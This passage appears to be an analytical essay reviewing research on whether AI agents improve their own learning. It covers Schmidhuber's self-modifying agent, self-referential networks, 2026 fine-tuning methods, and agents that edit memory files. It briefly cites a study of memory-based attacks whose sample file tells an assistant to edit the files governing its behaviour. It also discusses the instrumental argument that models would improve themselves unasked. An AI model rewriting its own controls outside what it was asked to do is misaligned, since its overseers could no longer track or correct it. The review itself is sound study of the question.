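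Now suppose B only affects how the agent makes later changes. At time 300 it leads to a further change, C, and the agent earns 40 over the next 100 steps. If the test is at time 400 instead of 300, the total reward is 85. The rate since B is then 55/200, or 0.275, and the rate since A is 75/300, or 0.25, so B survives. The reward since a change includes everything earned through later changes, so learning how to improve can eventually be rewarded. Byrnes's young bird lacked this delayed credit, because its practice earned nothing at the time. But a test at time 300 would have undone B before it led to C. Schmidhuber and colleagues therefore included an instruction that ends a series of changes and postpones the test until several more rewards have come in.

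The test can't show that a change caused the faster reward. A useless change survives if a useful one happens to follow it, or if the tasks become easier. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has to judge each change from a single experience, so a later test can still remove any change. They also accept that the method makes little sense in a world where rewards keep shrinking whatever the agent does.

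### What the agent did and what its designers supplied

In their main experiment on self-modification, the agent had to calculate functions that ranged from x + y to (x + y − z)⁸. A result within 0.0001 of the right one earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. After about 100 million trials, the agent could calculate the hardest function almost perfectly, using two subtractions and then squaring the result three times. It had changed itself about 500,000 times, and only about 200 of those changes survived. It began to change itself much more often early in its life, then less often near the end, when it had little left to learn.

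This design comes closest to self-improvement driven by task reward alone. Nobody rewarded the agent for changing itself or told it which changes were good. The reward for correct results determined which changes lasted. A change could also affect how the agent made later changes.

The designers still supplied a great deal. They wrote the rule for undoing changes and the seven instructions, including the one that raises a chosen probability by 15 per cent, and they kept every instruction's probability above zero. They also arranged the functions in order of difficulty and moved the agent on to harder ones as its reward sped up. Schmidhuber and colleagues estimate that random search would need about 10¹⁷ trials to find the hardest function, a billion times as many as their agent took. But random search gets no help from easier functions, so much of this advantage may come from the schedule.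 An ordinary learner with the same schedule would be a fairer comparison.

Their maze experiments isolate the undo rule's effect better, because a fixed learning rule made all the changes. In the version that carried learning over between sets of goals, the agent with the undo rule took 0.87 million steps in total instead of 1.82 million, and ended with 63 changes in force instead of 996. After finding the fifth goal, for example, the agent was so committed to that solution that the sixth was harder to find, and the undo rule reversed some of this commitment.

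In the function experiment, the agent also had no way to work out from its own record what needed to change. The instruction for changing a probability took its target directly from the program, and no other instruction could pass it a calculated result. The agent's own actions did produce a lasting improvement, but its changes began as random guesses, which the test then selected among.

### Networks that change their own weights

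Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, removed more of the designers' machinery. Their network rewrites all of its own weights as it runs, including the weights that determine how it will rewrite itself next. No optimiser adjusts them. The procedure is:

1. Start with a random network and let it act for 1,000 steps while it changes itself.
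2. Add the changed network to a pool, along with its average reward.
3. Choose a network from the pool, strongly favouring those with high rewards, and run it for another 1,000 steps.
4. Repeat.

The success-story agent has a single history and returns to an earlier point in it when a change fails, while this method keeps many histories and spends most of its computing time on the best ones.

The first test was a bandit in which one arm always gives a reward and the other never does. The networks solved it after about 40 rounds, but random changes of a well-chosen size worked just as well. The second task was to balance a pole on a moving cart. The networks' own changes led to faster progress than random ones, and the resulting policy kept the pole up for about 100 steps. In a third test, the good arm switched at random intervals, and the networks learned to follow it if they received the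 reward as an input.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber take the pole result as a sign that selection favoured networks that were good at improving themselves. Alternatively, a network's own changes may have been a better source of variation than random noise from the start. Comparing the changes that early and late networks make would help settle this. Kirsch and Schmidhuber describe their experiments as minimal and leave open whether choosing which networks to run is itself a simple kind of optimiser. A dog breeder does something similar, selecting among animals without deciding how they should differ.

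Changing weights and changing memory are not fundamentally different, because a large enough network with fixed weights could store a second network's weights in its memory and change them there in all the same ways. A fixed-weight learner such as the bandit agent can therefore, in principle, change how it learns, but only within an episode.

*Automating AI Research* (Kirsch, 2025) distinguishes learning, which makes an agent's reward rise over time, from learning to learn, which makes it rise faster and faster. A steady rate of improvement is therefore not evidence that an agent has become better at improving.

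### Making a language model's reflection last

Three methods from 2026 put what a language model gains from reflection into its weights. The first, *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, dates from February. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, from September, describes retrospection-only fine-tuning (ROFT). *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), also from September, applies a form of self-distillation to mathematics. In distillation, one model learns to match the predictions of another, called the teacher.

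| Method | Who chose to reflect | What training strengthened | Largest or main gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiential Reinforcement Learning | The designers, after every imperfect first attempt | Attempts and reflections, according to reward, then successful second attempts | 0.87 on Sokoban, against 0.06 for ordinary reinforcement learning |
| ROFT | The designers, after every attempt | The model's explanation of the attempt, with no reward | From 44.2 to 49.2 per cent on software repairs |
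| Yin and colleagues | The model within its answers; the designers for the rewrites | Predictions of a copy that sees the solution, and shorter correct rewrites | From 19.5 to 66.0 per cent on competition mathematics |

In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, the reflection gets the same reward as the second attempt. This outcome reward covers two attempts and includes no bonus for reflecting. The last step of training teaches the model to give the successful second answer immediately, without the reflection. The finished model plays better but doesn't need to reflect, like the model in the earlier example that learned from answers with the wrong starts removed.

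The 0.81 gain on Sokoban came from a Qwen model with four billion parameters, tested on puzzles it had not seen. When the researchers replaced the reflection with a record of the first attempt and a general request to do better, the model still scored 0.59, so about two thirds of the gain came from trying again and training on the results. Reflection mattered more in FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes. There the model scored 0.94 with reflection, 0.60 without it, and 0.86 after ordinary reinforcement learning.

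The researchers had hidden the rules of both games and replaced the usual symbols with letters, so some of what lasted was probably knowledge of the games rather than a better way of thinking. Bad lessons could also last. When the model reflected on its successes as well as its failures, it sometimes wrote shortcuts that worked for only one puzzle. The method also stored successful reflections for later use, and in one model removing this store raised the Sokoban score from 0.20 to 0.24. The researchers suspect the store had preserved early mistakes.

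ROFT is a cleaner test of whether analysis can change later behaviour, because it trains only on the analysis. The agent, a model with four billion parameters, tries to repair a fault in real software. It is then prompted to identify an important assumption or decision, the evidence for or against it, any correction, and when the lesson applies. Fine-tuning raises the probability of this analysis but not of the actions in the attempt. The agent is not shown any stored analyses in later attempts, so any benefit must come from changes to its weights.

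On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks, ROFT improved the model's score by five points after 20 updates. GRPO reached 48.0 per cent after 40 updates, 1.2 points lower than ROFT, but that gap is six tasks, too few to show that ROFT is better. On a harder set, the paper reports a rise from 23.9 per cent to 26.8 in one place and 29.0 in another. ROFT did equally well on SWE-bench Verified when the model was never told whether its repair had passed the final tests. However, the researchers had already used such results to choose the training tasks, keeping only those that the original model sometimes solved and sometimes failed.

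The most relevant result comes from a version in which the prompt asked the model to explain how it could have solved the task more directly. Its later attempts used 11.7 per cent fewer tokens and 13.1 per cent fewer turns than under the usual prompt, although training did not penalise length. This is what we would expect if the analysis itself affected how the agent later worked. But the researchers, not the agent, chose what to analyse.

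The claim that ROFT can teach tasks beyond the model's reach is weaker. The original model failed two of the tasks in all 64 attempts, and after training on each one separately, it solved them 1.75 and 3.29 per cent of the time. A model with a true success rate of 1.75 per cent would still fail all 64 attempts about a third of the time, so the original model may already have had a small chance of success. ROFT's progress in training also levelled off after about 20 updates, so by Kirsch's measure the agent learned but did not become better at learning. Repetitive explanations may have caused the plateau.

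Yin and colleagues also report a large gain, but much of it may come from recovering an ability the model already had. Qwen3-8B can answer briefly or in a "thinking" mode that reasons at length. The researchers trained and tested it in the brief mode, where it started at 19.5 per cent, but the same untrained model scores 62.1 per cent in thinking mode. During training, its brief-mode answers grew from an average of about 3,900 tokens to 17,600, close to the 18,100 of thinking mode. Gemma-4-12B-IT, which started at 56.2 per cent, rose only to 63.6.

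The teacher in this method is a copy of the model that also sees a correct solution, so training relies on much more than results. After each update, the researchers replace the teacher with a copy of the improved model. Without the shorter rewrites, Qwen3-8B reached 65.8 per cent with an updated teacher and 48.0 per cent with one that never changed. As training went on, the updated teacher became less likely to end a wrong answer and more likely to write a word such as "wait", so improvements from one round helped to teach the next. The rewrites added only 0.2 points. Their prompt asked the model to remove detours and reflection, so they mainly limited the length of its answers.

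### Notes and instructions that an agent can edit

A language model can also make lasting changes without new weights, by writing notes or instructions for its later sessions. Agents that do this offer the best chance of seeing a model improve its methods without being asked. This is a stricter condition than improving without being rewarded. ROFT doesn't reward reflection, for example, but its prompt tells the model to reflect. If the instrumental argument is right, models should improve their methods even when nobody has suggested it.

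Some agents already have a way to carry improvements in their thinking from one problem to the next. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) examined the source code of coding agents and found that five treat every task as new, while five others keep some memory between sessions. In two of the agents with memory, Cline and Gemini CLI, the language model writes instructions that the program loads into later sessions. In Codex CLI, a background process extracts memories without the model choosing what to keep. Source code is good evidence of what an agent can do, but it doesn't show which instructions an agent wrote or whether they improved its work.

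An agent that seems to improve its thinking spontaneously may have been told to do so. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an agent with memory files that persist when its context resets. The file it received at the start tells it to find and fix the cause when a memory keeps failing, so an agent that made such a repair would be following instructions. *Bad Memory* (2026), a study of attacks through agents' memories, includes a sample instruction file that tells a personal assistant to develop its own abilities by editing the files that control its behaviour. Neither example is evidence that an agent changed its methods without being asked.

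Agents may still change their methods without being asked in everyday use, where outsiders rarely see the full record. A convincing report of such a change would need to include a log of it and every instruction the agent had received, including those in its memory files and tool descriptions. It would also need to compare the agent's later work with and without the change, since an agent can make its methods worse by rewriting them.

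*Layered Mutability* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that restored an agent's edited description of itself to the original wording. Afterward, the agent's output still differed from an unedited agent's nearly as much as it had before the restoration. This may be because the agent kept 50 memories from when the edit was in force, but the pilot didn't test clearing the memory as well, so it can't confirm this. Restoring an agent's old instructions may therefore not be enough to show what the new ones had done. The pilot also measured how much the output differed, not how good it was, so it shows that the change lasted but not whether it was an improvement.

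### Improvement as an assigned job

Some agents improve AI systems as their main task. The agent in *ReCreate* (2026) studies other agents' successes and failures and rewrites their prompts, tools and memories so that those agents do better on later tasks. It does the analysis itself, and the changes are meant to last. But it is assigned this work in its system prompt, and it improves other agents rather than itself.

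Language models can also do AI research more broadly. Kirsch describes "AI scientists", language models that form hypotheses, run experiments and interpret the results.

A model that can do research on language models has some of the means to improve itself that Omohundro's argument requires. That doesn't mean it would do this research unless someone assigned it. An engineer who designs better engines at work may never think about how to design more efficiently. The research also doesn't directly change the model that does it, though developers can decide to use the results in training a later model.

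Such work also can't show what rewarding results alone would produce, because language models have already learned from human text. A relevant test would give an agent trained only on results a long series of ordinary problems and a place to keep notes, without telling it to improve. If the agent spent some of its time working out why its methods were failing, wrote down better ones, and solved later problems more often because of them, it would have improved its own thinking.
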